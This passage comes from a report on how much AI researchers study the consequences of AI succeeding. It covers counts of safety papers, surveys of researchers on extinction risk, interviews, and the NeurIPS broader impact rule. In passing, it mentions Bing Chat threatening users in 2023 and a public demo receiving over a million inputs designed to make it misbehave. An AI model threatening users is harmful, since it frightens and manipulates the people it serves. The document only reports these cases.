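At the three conferences, by contrast, the number of safety papers rose from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026. Both findings can be true, because the conference team counted only safety papers, which are a small part of what Markus and colleagues called societal, and its data end two years later. The increase was especially rapid between 2023 and 2024, after Russell had published his essay. The loss of human control was one of the consequences he called neglected, and that complaint is now partly out of date, because about one in twelve papers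 at the field's leading conferences is on safety.

Some of the increase may come from a change in vocabulary. An author who studied robustness in 2019 had less reason to call the work safety than one writing in 2026, and a model that sorts papers by their abstracts is likely to be affected by such wording. The line between safety and capability work is also blurred. Alignment training, the second most common topic of safety papers at the conferences after interpretability (the study of how models work inside), teaches a model to behave as people want and also tends to make it a better product. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study which found that many tests meant to show how harmless AI systems are reflected how capable the systems were in general.

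### Thirty-four papers out of 55,794

Technical safety research is only one kind of consequences analysis, and the conference data can be used to separate it roughly from other kinds. The language model gave each of the 2,328 safety papers one of 17 labels. The labels closest to post-success analysis were "policy and governance", with 26 papers, and "strategy and forecasting", with 8. Interpretability, by comparison, had 657. The two labels closest to post-success analysis together cover 34 papers, or about 0.06% of the 55,794 that the conferences accepted.

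The figure is a lower bound on how much of this work AI researchers do. Each paper has a single label, so one that proposes a way to monitor AI systems and then discusses at length what governments should do with it counts only as monitoring. Ethics and fairness papers are in a separate class and are not among the 2,328. A paper about AI and wages doesn't clearly fit any of the four classes, so the model may have put it anywhere. Researchers also publish work on economics or politics more often in journals, books and reports than at machine learning conferences, and this count would not include Russell's own essay.

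The labels can also overcount. A paper on how to regulate today's chatbots is about policy, but it may not discuss life after general-purpose AI. Small corrections wouldn't change the result, though, since even twenty times as many papers would make up only 1.2% of the total. Judging by what these conferences publish, Russell was right that AI researchers seldom ask what happens if they succeed, and the growth of safety research has done little to change that.

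People who measure safety research have also tended to leave such work out. Toner and Acharya found a group of papers on the risks and future of AI, but discussed it in an appendix because they had defined safety as technical research. ETO's definition excludes indirect effects on society, most public policy research and arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean. Markus and colleagues would include these subjects, but their total combines them with work on hate speech and public health. None of these counts has a separate category for research on a world in which AI has succeeded.

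### What papers present as valuable

Birhane and colleagues took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and noted every property that the papers presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation (a method working beyond the cases it was built on) in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. The researchers also looked specifically for ethical principles, but no paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

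They also examined how each paper justified its choice of project. Sixty-eight papers mentioned no need in society, and 17 named one without explaining how the research would help to meet it. The other 15 made the connection, four of them rigorously. Ninety-eight papers did not refer to any possible negative effect, one mentioned the possibility and one discussed it.

Birhane and colleagues argue that authors write conference papers to persuade reviewers from their own field, so highly cited papers are a good guide to what the field rewards. But the 100 highly cited papers they studied do not represent the many thousands of others. Technical papers can also be expected to emphasise performance, since a method that performs badly is seldom worth publishing. An author who improves a general-purpose algorithm may also not know who will use it or for what.

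But that excuse would apply equally to benefits, and 32 papers mentioned a social need while only two mentioned a possible harm. Casper and colleagues take the study as a sign that AI researchers may be inclined to produce evidence of AI's benefits rather than its dangers. The gap between 32 and two supports that reading better than the high score for performance does. All 100 papers date from before 2020, when NeurIPS first asked authors for broader impact statements, so the 98% describes habits that may have changed since.

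Jiang and colleagues extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts from 86 computer science conferences and journals between 2013 and 2022. Two of their ten values related to consequences. One covered fairness, bias, privacy and ethics, and the other covered implications for society. In AI fields such as computer vision, authors mostly stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, much as Birhane and colleagues had found in their smaller sample. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade, which suggests that authors grew more explicit about the merits of their work in general. It isn't evidence that they became more concerned with society. Abstracts also have less room than the rest of a paper to discuss consequences.

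### What companies publish

In Birhane and colleagues' sample, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% ten years later. If companies published little on safety, that would affect the whole field.

Strauss and colleagues compared papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from six leading universities, crediting each institution in proportion to its number of authors. They found that 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' were about safety or reliability. Both figures are several times higher than ETO's 2%, but the collection covers only generative AI papers from institutions that are unusually active in the subject, and its definition of safety or reliability includes work to make products more reliable.

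The companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them, mostly before release. They largely left research on ethics and bias to the universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words about the risks of AI in use, such as "misinformation", "persuasion", "hallucinations" and "copyright law", and for areas such as medicine and finance. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with AI's influence on behaviour, and none examined addiction or people's relationships with chatbots.

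Those low figures come from a keyword search, which would miss a study of people who fall in love with chatbots unless the study contained one of the listed words. The search also picked up papers that had nothing to do with harm. Only 18% of the finance papers, for example, were about safety or reliability, so many of the rest may just have applied AI to finance. The search supports the modest conclusion that companies published little about how their products affect the people who use them, and that universities did not publish much more.

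In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke looked at how the share of safety research changed over time at three companies. He gave a language model the titles of 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and asked how likely each was to be about safety. The share fell at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety, but rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind.

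A reader of the study pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety articles on a separate website that Finke had not searched, which could account for some or all of the decline. Another noted that DeepMind publishes much scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its share. The counts are also small, and Finke warned that a blog post and a research paper are not equivalent. His results are not reliable enough to rank the companies or to show that any of them changed its priorities.

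### Quality, influence and unpublished work

A count gives a trivial study the same weight as a careful one. The team that classified the conference papers considered scoring them by their relevance to the most extreme risks, but found that language models did this poorly and that people could disagree too. The 999 safety papers of 2026 may therefore include many that would do little to help people control a very capable system.

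Citations give some idea of influence. In Strauss and colleagues' data, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22, so the companies' choice of safety topics probably has more influence than their number of papers suggests. But citations mostly measure attention from other researchers. A count of conference papers leaves out Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, although it reached far more people than most of those papers.

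Unpublished work is a more serious problem, because it can change safety's share of published work without any change in the research. If a company with 100 finished projects, ten of them on safety, publishes everything, safety makes up 10% of its published work. If it keeps 60 of its capability projects secret for commercial reasons, the share rises to 25%. Something like this may be happening. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the institutions they studied published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind, and observers say AI companies seldom reveal how they improve their main models.

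Companies can also hold back bad news. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft search assistant that threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Secrecy about capability work makes safety's share look too large, but secrecy about failures has the opposite effect, and outsiders cannot tell which effect is greater.

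Even a perfect count would not show how large the share should be. Finke thinks it should be very high but does not argue for a figure. Semafor's reporter said 30,000 safety papers in five years sounded like a lot for such a young technology, and asked how many papers on car safety had appeared before the Model T. The comparison works for harms that come one at a time, since engineers can study each crash and improve the next car. It is weaker for the loss of control over machines that Russell fears, because people might not get to try again.

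The right amount of research depends on which questions remain open and whether more papers would help to answer them. Technical safety now has thousands of papers, and one could reasonably question how much another thousand would add. It is harder to question the value of more papers on post-success analysis, since the count at the machine learning conferences was 34. The counts also don't show why researchers left the subject out. Some may never have thought about it, while others may have thought about it a good deal and decided that a conference paper was the wrong place to discuss it.

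## What researchers say in surveys and interviews

Researchers who never write about the consequences of AI may still think about them, and several teams have asked researchers for their views. The main results seem to contradict each other. In one survey, about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) as their biggest worry. In another, up to half gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

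### The University College London survey

The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London (UCL). In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from a list of 165,226 who had posted AI-related papers on arXiv since 2020. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 usable responses came from 4.3% of the people invited. About three quarters of those respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 81% were men.

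Most of the questions offered fixed answers, but one, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open, and 3,718 people answered it. Sorting the replies with software worked badly, so the team read them and gave each one up to three labels. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), the team's main coder described spending a summer labelling the replies and acknowledged that her judgement had shaped the categories. The table shows the seven most common worries and three others that relate to the success of AI.

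| Greatest worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Nearly a quarter of the replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam noticed that few of these people said which use they meant or who would be to blame, and she suspects that "misuse" is often a catch-all.

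The 3.4% figure understates how many researchers worry most about very capable AI, because the team gave some closely related fears other labels. Existential risk, alignment and control, disempowerment, "advanced AI" and unspecified fears about safety add up to 12%. Adding the impact on jobs, which some respondents expected to be massive, brings the total to 19%. Both totals are upper limits, since one reply could have several labels and many people who mentioned jobs were probably thinking of the next few years. So at least four in five respondents named something other than the consequences of success.

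Of the researchers who answered, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In an official survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Researchers and the public nevertheless picked the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Most researchers also thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting priorities for AI research.

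O'Donovan and colleagues also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly what Russell calls general-purpose AI, but they let respondents define the term themselves. Half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% versus 1%), but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

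### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, the group that summarised Michie's 1972 poll, has run its own surveys since 2016. In October 2023 it invited everyone who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year, and paid those who took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in a journal in 2025 and reports the results from 2,778 people, 15% of those contacted.

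Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of the respondents, 38% gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%. Although 68% thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more.

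Each person also answered one of three more direct questions. When asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, 47% put the chance at 10% or more. The share was 51% for a second version, which specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI, and 41% for a third.

The higher figure for the second version is odd, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, and extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction by any route. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the gap is small enough to be partly chance. Still, answers to the narrower question should have been clearly lower. Perhaps naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine. Either way, these percentages look more like rough impressions than worked-out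 estimates.

In September 2026, AI Impacts published a later round of its survey, using answers collected in December 2024. According to the Hungarian financial news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the group sent 19,874 invitations, received replies from about 10% and analysed 1,580 of those replies. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment had risen from 5% to 10%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The answers predate the AI incidents of summer 2026.

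Grace and colleagues also asked in 2023 how much society should prioritise AI safety research, which they defined as research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities. Seventy per cent of respondents wanted it to have more priority, up from 49% in 2016.

Some respondents were also asked about Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which is close to what Wiener had said about his bottle factory. More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and more than half thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. These answers are consistent, because a problem can be important and still too early to work on, and they show how researchers can accept Russell's concern and continue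 to work on something else.

Another result supports Russell more directly. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Grace and colleagues mention this to show that people with strong views on the subject did not dominate the survey. It also means that about nine in ten of the published AI researchers who responded had not, by their own account, thought extensively about what would follow if their field succeeded.

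Researchers' views on the pace of AI progress may have shifted since 2023. In that year's survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them more optimistic for humanity, and 39% preferred faster progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so the change in the numbers doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

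### How both answers can be true

A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity this century and be certain that fake videos are influencing elections now. If asked what worries her most, she may well honestly say misinformation, and the UCL team would count her among the large majority who did not name existential risk. If asked how likely extinction is, she would honestly say 10%, and AI Impacts would count her among the half who think it a serious possibility.

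The open question allows only one main worry, so a person's other fears don't appear in the results. It also suggests no answers, and people tend to mention what has been on their minds lately. The likelihood question, by contrast, mentions extinction to people who might never have brought it up, and asks them for a number even if they have no estimate in mind.

The AI Impacts data support this explanation, because the survey got results closer to UCL's when it asked a question more like UCL's. Grace and colleagues showed respondents eleven worrying scenarios and asked how much concern each one deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. For near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless, the figure was 47%.

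A person who fully believed there was a 10% chance of everyone dying might be expected to put it ahead of fake videos. Some respondents may have written 10% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Others may believe the number without feeling alarmed, as people often do with remote dangers to themselves. The UCL result is therefore some evidence that researchers aren't firmly committed to their estimates of extinction risk. It is poor evidence that they think extinction very unlikely, because nobody at UCL asked them how likely they thought it was.

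### The quarrel over method

O'Donovan and colleagues think the framing of the AI Impacts survey undermines the value of its findings. In their view, it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

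*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reported similar complaints from other researchers when the 2023 results first appeared. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many of them assumed machines would become better than people at everything, which not every researcher expects, and he doubted that most respondents had carefully analysed the risks. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy, which also funded the centre behind ETO's count of safety papers.

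Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that this need not exclude other questions. She added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity. Her paper concedes to critics that the respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that because wording affected the answers so much, even the average answer may be a poor guide to the truth.

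Comparison with the AI Impacts survey also shows weak points in the UCL survey. AI Impacts paid respondents and revealed little about the subject in its invitation, so that it wouldn't hear only from enthusiasts. UCL paid nothing and had about half the response rate. AI Impacts also tested several wordings on random groups, which showed how much wording affects the answers, while UCL relied on one open question and on one coder's first draft of the categories.

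The UCL team has its own commitments. Its survey was part of the Public Voices in AI programme, and its paper ends by urging policymakers and researchers to work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The team presents the 3% as a correction to the emphasis on long-term danger. That claims more than the question can support, because a list of people's greatest worries doesn't show that their lesser worries are unfounded or deserve no research.

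### Three smaller surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues report that in a survey of 475 people, published by the AAAI in 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is compatible with UCL's finding that half of researchers think AGI is inevitable, because a person can expect it to arrive by some other route. When asked to choose between two priorities, 77% of the AAAI's respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. This result is hard to interpret because the preferred option sounds so reasonable, and the survey doesn't show how many of the 77% spend any time on the risks.

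Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of about 8%, and used latent profile analysis to group them by the pattern of their answers. The largest group, 41% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of scientists were simply positive, and fewer than 10% were sceptical. A single question about whether benefits outweigh risks can't identify people who see both as high. Many of UCL's 87% may have seen serious dangers and expected even larger gains.

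Loakman and Lin (2026) found more negative views in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, for which they surveyed 76 practitioners from academia and industry and 212 members of the public in 2025. Among the practitioners, 46% viewed AI's present impact on society negatively, and 51% expected its future impact to be negative. Among the public, the figures were 83% and 77%. Loakman and Lin suggest that some practitioners with negative views may stay in the field to steer it towards better uses.

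With 76 practitioners, the difference between 46% and 51% is about four people. Loakman and Lin recruited respondents through university email lists, social media and industry contacts, and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample may reflect a few circles of acquaintances. The survey is too small and informal to overturn the UCL result, in which only 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Still, it suggests that a larger team should repeat UCL's question, since the UCL answers date from the summer of 2024.

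### Who should answer for the results

Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because developers of earlier technologies had found it easy to shift responsibility onto users.

The answers to the open question fit that older habit better. The most common worries were about what other people might do with AI, and in these replies the technology and its makers appear neutral. Fewer respondents worried about problems on the researchers' side, such as hype, poorly understood models or the profit motive. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence here of a division of moral labour, in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for how its results are used.

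*Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that researchers wanted the public to be involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning after the main decisions about what to build. They also wanted AI to reflect human values but paid little attention to research in the social sciences, where people study those values.

The two-thirds figure might not contradict any of this, because respondents could easily have taken "the people who create AI systems" to mean somebody else. A university researcher who publishes a training method may believe that creators are responsible but think of the creator as the company that sells the finished product. The UCL question did not ask respondents whether they counted themselves as creators.

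### Twenty computer scientists

Interviews can get closer than surveys to what people do. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers at ten North American universities about how they consider the unintended consequences of their own work. Half were professors and half were doctoral students or postdocs. Nine worked mainly in AI, and all 20 did applied research that had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public.

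All 20 said that researchers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 could describe at least one unintended consequence of their own work. Yet none considered such consequences as a regular part of their research. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. They considered consequences when a form required it or after something had gone wrong. One student released a demonstration of a language system, expecting few people to notice, and the public sent it over a million inputs designed to make it misbehave. Another changed her research topic after reading comments about her project on Reddit.

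The interviewees gave several reasons. Many did not know how to begin. A new professor of AI and robotics felt responsible but was "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". None of the interviewees used the existing aids, such as card sets that prompt designers to imagine who might be harmed. Students relied on their supervisors to spot problems, while some professors assumed that students had learned to do this in ethics courses.

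American universities have institutional review boards, which check that experiments treat their human subjects properly. Other interviewees believed that a board's approval also covered a project's effects on society. But federal rules bar the boards from considering such effects, and a project without human subjects may never reach a board.

Good intentions were another reason. One student said that "researchers like us aren't trying to create something that could be harmful". A professor whose work was meant to reduce a social problem saw little point in worrying about its negative side.

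Many also thought their work was too far from any product to matter. They described it as a prototype or a step towards future work, but none could say at what stage someone ought to start asking about consequences. A professor of robotics said that "there are no consequences in academia". One student had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for an American intelligence agency to spy on people. He had not anticipated this, but came to accept it because the project was funded partly for that purpose.

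Researchers also described pressure to publish. A professor of machine learning said the common attitude when results are close is "I don't want to stop and think about" consequences. A doctoral student said a project had to clear technical hurdles, but consequences were "never one of those hurdles". Two researchers who discovered harmful effects after publication wanted to warn their readers, but could not revise the papers without retracting them or adding substantial new work.

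The interviewees' unanimous agreement that consequences are important is weak evidence, because twenty people cannot represent computer science and an interviewer who asks about consequences is likely to be told that they matter. Their admissions that they neglect consequences are stronger evidence, since people seldom exaggerate their own neglect to a stranger. The interviews were about the side effects of particular projects. If researchers find it hard to think about what a single prototype might do, they are unlikely to be spending their working hours on what general-purpose AI would do.

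### Responsibility spread along a chain

One doctoral student told Do and co-authors that some colleagues leave broader impacts to "policymakers or someone else". *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), by David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus, examines who that someone else might be, drawing on interviews with 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Engineers build modern AI systems from modules written by other people. Suppose one team trains a general model for recognising images, another adapts it to faces, a third builds it into a camera, and a school buys the camera to watch its pupils. Each team can say, with some justification, that someone else made the decision that mattered.

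Widder and Nafus found that engineers often regarded the questions in ethics guidelines as outside their power, competence or responsibility. The engineers assumed that these questions were the job of people earlier or later in the supply chain. Such guidelines usually assume that somebody can see and control the whole system, but in a long supply chain nobody can. Widder and Nafus therefore proposed that engineers start from their existing relationships, such as those with their component suppliers and the people who use their work.

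The engineers were partly right, since the team that trained the image model could not have foreseen the school. But everyone feels less responsible for a module the more uses it has, and general-purpose AI would have more uses than any other module. The engineers' reasoning would excuse its makers from considering almost any of its consequences.

In the essay *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), Philip Agre described the difficulty from his own experience of trying to reform AI. He took his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s and, by his account, arrived knowing a great deal of mathematics and computing but very little else. His training had taught him to read any text by asking how to turn it into a working mechanism. He could not turn philosophy and social theory into mechanisms, so they seemed to him vague and empty. It took him years to learn to read them on their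 own terms.

Agre wanted to change the field's assumption that intelligent behaviour consists of making a plan in the head and then carrying it out. He and a fellow student, David Chapman, built a program that played a video game by responding to each situation as it came up. He found that colleagues took a criticism seriously only if it came with a working system, and that they then tended to describe the system in their usual terms and lose the criticism. He concluded that a reformer needs a split identity, working on both design and critique.

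Agre's essay is one man's memory of a dispute he largely lost, and it is more about theories of the mind than effects on society. But it helps explain UCL's finding that researchers want AI to reflect human values yet ignore social science, because if Agre was typical, many of them were never taught to read social science.

### Researchers close to the frontier

Researchers talk more readily about large consequences when interviewers ask about the field as a whole. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 of 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They most often feared that it would concentrate power and that progress would speed up out of public view. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive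 growth than those at the leading companies, and the interviewees disagreed about what governments should do.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, has filmed interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes the twelve interviews released by then. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. He said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong advised viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary. Palisade acknowledges that it recruited through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some people hold such views and stay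 in their jobs, but not how many.

### Wanting the research and doing it

The 70% who wanted safety research to have higher priority in 2023 had published in leading conferences and journals, yet safety papers are still a small minority at three of those conferences. The respondents may still have meant what they said, because Grace and colleagues asked what society should prioritise and did not ask whether respondents would do the work themselves. A specialist in computer vision can want more safety research without wanting to do it. The interviews by Do and colleagues are better evidence of a gap between concern and practice, because the same people described both.

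All these figures also depend on who replied. More than nine in ten of the people UCL invited never started its questionnaire, and 85% of those AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If the people who didn't respond had different views from those who did, the results could be far off in either direction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer requests for extra work from strangers. She told Scientific American that surveys probably attract junior people who get fewer emails and people who are eager to be heard. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might have had other priorities.

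*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a small survey at Harvard University, in which the audience at a public event answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Their average estimate of the risk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. Self-selection is one cause of the gap, since the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, but they also answered two years later and in a slightly different format.

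Nobody knows in which direction surveys of AI researchers are biased. Dietterich's refusal suggests that people who reject the premise of the AI Impacts survey decline to take it, which would make the results too alarming. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, raises the opposite possibility, that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Grace and colleagues checked for bias in who had responded and found none large enough to matter much, but they could not find out the opinions of those who had not responded.

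The recent surveys probably miss many researchers at the leading AI companies, who build the most capable systems. AI Impacts finds people to invite through their publications, and according to Portfolio, it believes these researchers are under-represented because their companies publish less than they used to. The same would apply to UCL's list of authors.

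## What happened when researchers were required to state consequences

The computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed tended to consider consequences only when a form required it or something had gone wrong. If researchers neglect consequences mainly because nobody asks about them, requiring them to answer should change what they do. Since 2020, AI conferences and a funding programme at Stanford University have required researchers to discuss the consequences of their work. These requirements are the closest thing to an experiment on this question, but researchers were not randomly assigned to them, and most evaluations measured what researchers wrote rather than what they later built.

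### The NeurIPS rule of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS required each paper to include a broader impact statement covering the work's possible effects on society, both good and bad. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers wanted researchers to think about "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful products. Brent Hecht and other computer scientists had already proposed in 2018 that peer review should make authors address the harm their work might do.

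Complying took little effort. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors whose work was very theoretical or general could write that it did not apply. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) pointed out that the official guidance on penalties was contradictory. According to one page, reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but the call for papers allowed them to reject one on ethical grounds.

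Technical reviewers could also flag a paper, and the organisers sent flagged papers that were otherwise strong to a group of ethics advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 papers reached the advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed a problematic dataset. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions that year, so the advisers saw about one in 700, and authors risked little by writing a careless statement.

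### What the authors wrote

In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the conference's proceedings. Half were no longer than 138 words, and the shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came from the OpenAI paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. That statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis.

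About 10% of the papers effectively opted out of the requirement. Ashurst and colleagues counted any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and judged the shorter ones by hand. Seventy-four were ambiguous, so the share ranges from 7% to 11% depending on how they are classified. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications. Three quarters of the theorists wrote something, although the organisers had told them they didn't have to.

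Most authors wrote about consequences when NeurIPS asked them to, which was a big change from earlier habits. Only two of the 100 highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues read, all published before the rule, mentioned a possible harm. In 2020, 80% of the statements contained a synonym for "negative". The two figures don't measure the same thing, since a word search counts passing remarks as well as serious warnings, but the gap is too wide for the difference in method to explain.

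Researchers wrote somewhat more about good consequences than bad ones. The average statement used synonyms for "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. This measure is also crude, because an author can describe a benefit to hospitals or a risk of surveillance without using any of those synonyms.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and noted which subjects came up. The table shows the types of impact they counted, several of which could appear in one statement.

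| Type of impact | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Generalisability | 15% |
| Accuracy | 13% |
| Interpretability | 10% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Media and misinformation | 6% |
| Wider access to technology | 6% |

Some authors presented efficiency, accuracy and generalisability, which machine learning papers advertise anyway, as broader impacts without explaining who outside the field would gain. Others described benefits at length and added a brief caveat at the end. One team working on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, closed by saying that any such method might have military uses and that "Our work is no exception". Another team argued that its method only improved on existing capabilities and so was unlikely to help anyone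 misuse technology that was already available.

Nineteen of the 300 statements dealt with jobs and work. In one, researchers acknowledged that employers might use their planning program for community health workers to replace those workers with automated calls and texts. In thirty-one statements, researchers discussed when effects might appear, but they seldom did more than distinguish immediate effects from later ones. None of the eleven types of impact in the table is about general-purpose AI or life after its arrival.

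### Two hours at the end of a project

In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), Abuhamad and Rheault of Element AI, a Canadian company, asked 50 researchers how they had approached the broader impact statement. They recruited respondents through email lists, Slack channels and social media. About three quarters had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Of these, a large majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% had written it without help from anyone outside the team.

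More than three quarters of the authors surveyed believed that reviewers had ignored the statements, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Yet 43% were confident that theirs was adequate. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued the exercise because it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". The percentages are only a rough guide because the sample is small and people with strong opinions about the rule were probably more likely to respond.

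The timing may have mattered more than the authors' attitudes. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded from the wording of the statements that most authors wrote them near the end of the research, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when many projects were far along. Spending two hours on a statement at that stage might improve a paragraph, but it is unlikely to change the choice of problem or data.

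### From statements to checklists

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021, after the organisers surveyed authors and consulted more widely. They said authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. They introduced a checklist covering reproducibility and other good practice, including the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?"

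The new question concerned only harms, so authors could no longer satisfy it by listing benefits. But they could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, and it counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements, which authors could use for another experiment instead. The change also made the rule's effect harder to measure because, as Ashurst and colleagues pointed out, it is difficult to track how authors discuss harm when the discussion no longer has its own section.

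NeurIPS kept the checklist in 2026 and does not count it toward the nine-page limit, whereas a discussion in the body of the paper does count. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), a paper on how technical and ethical researchers can work together, quotes CVPR's policy, which "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work but does not require it. At ICLR, reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review.

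### Did a warning change the research?

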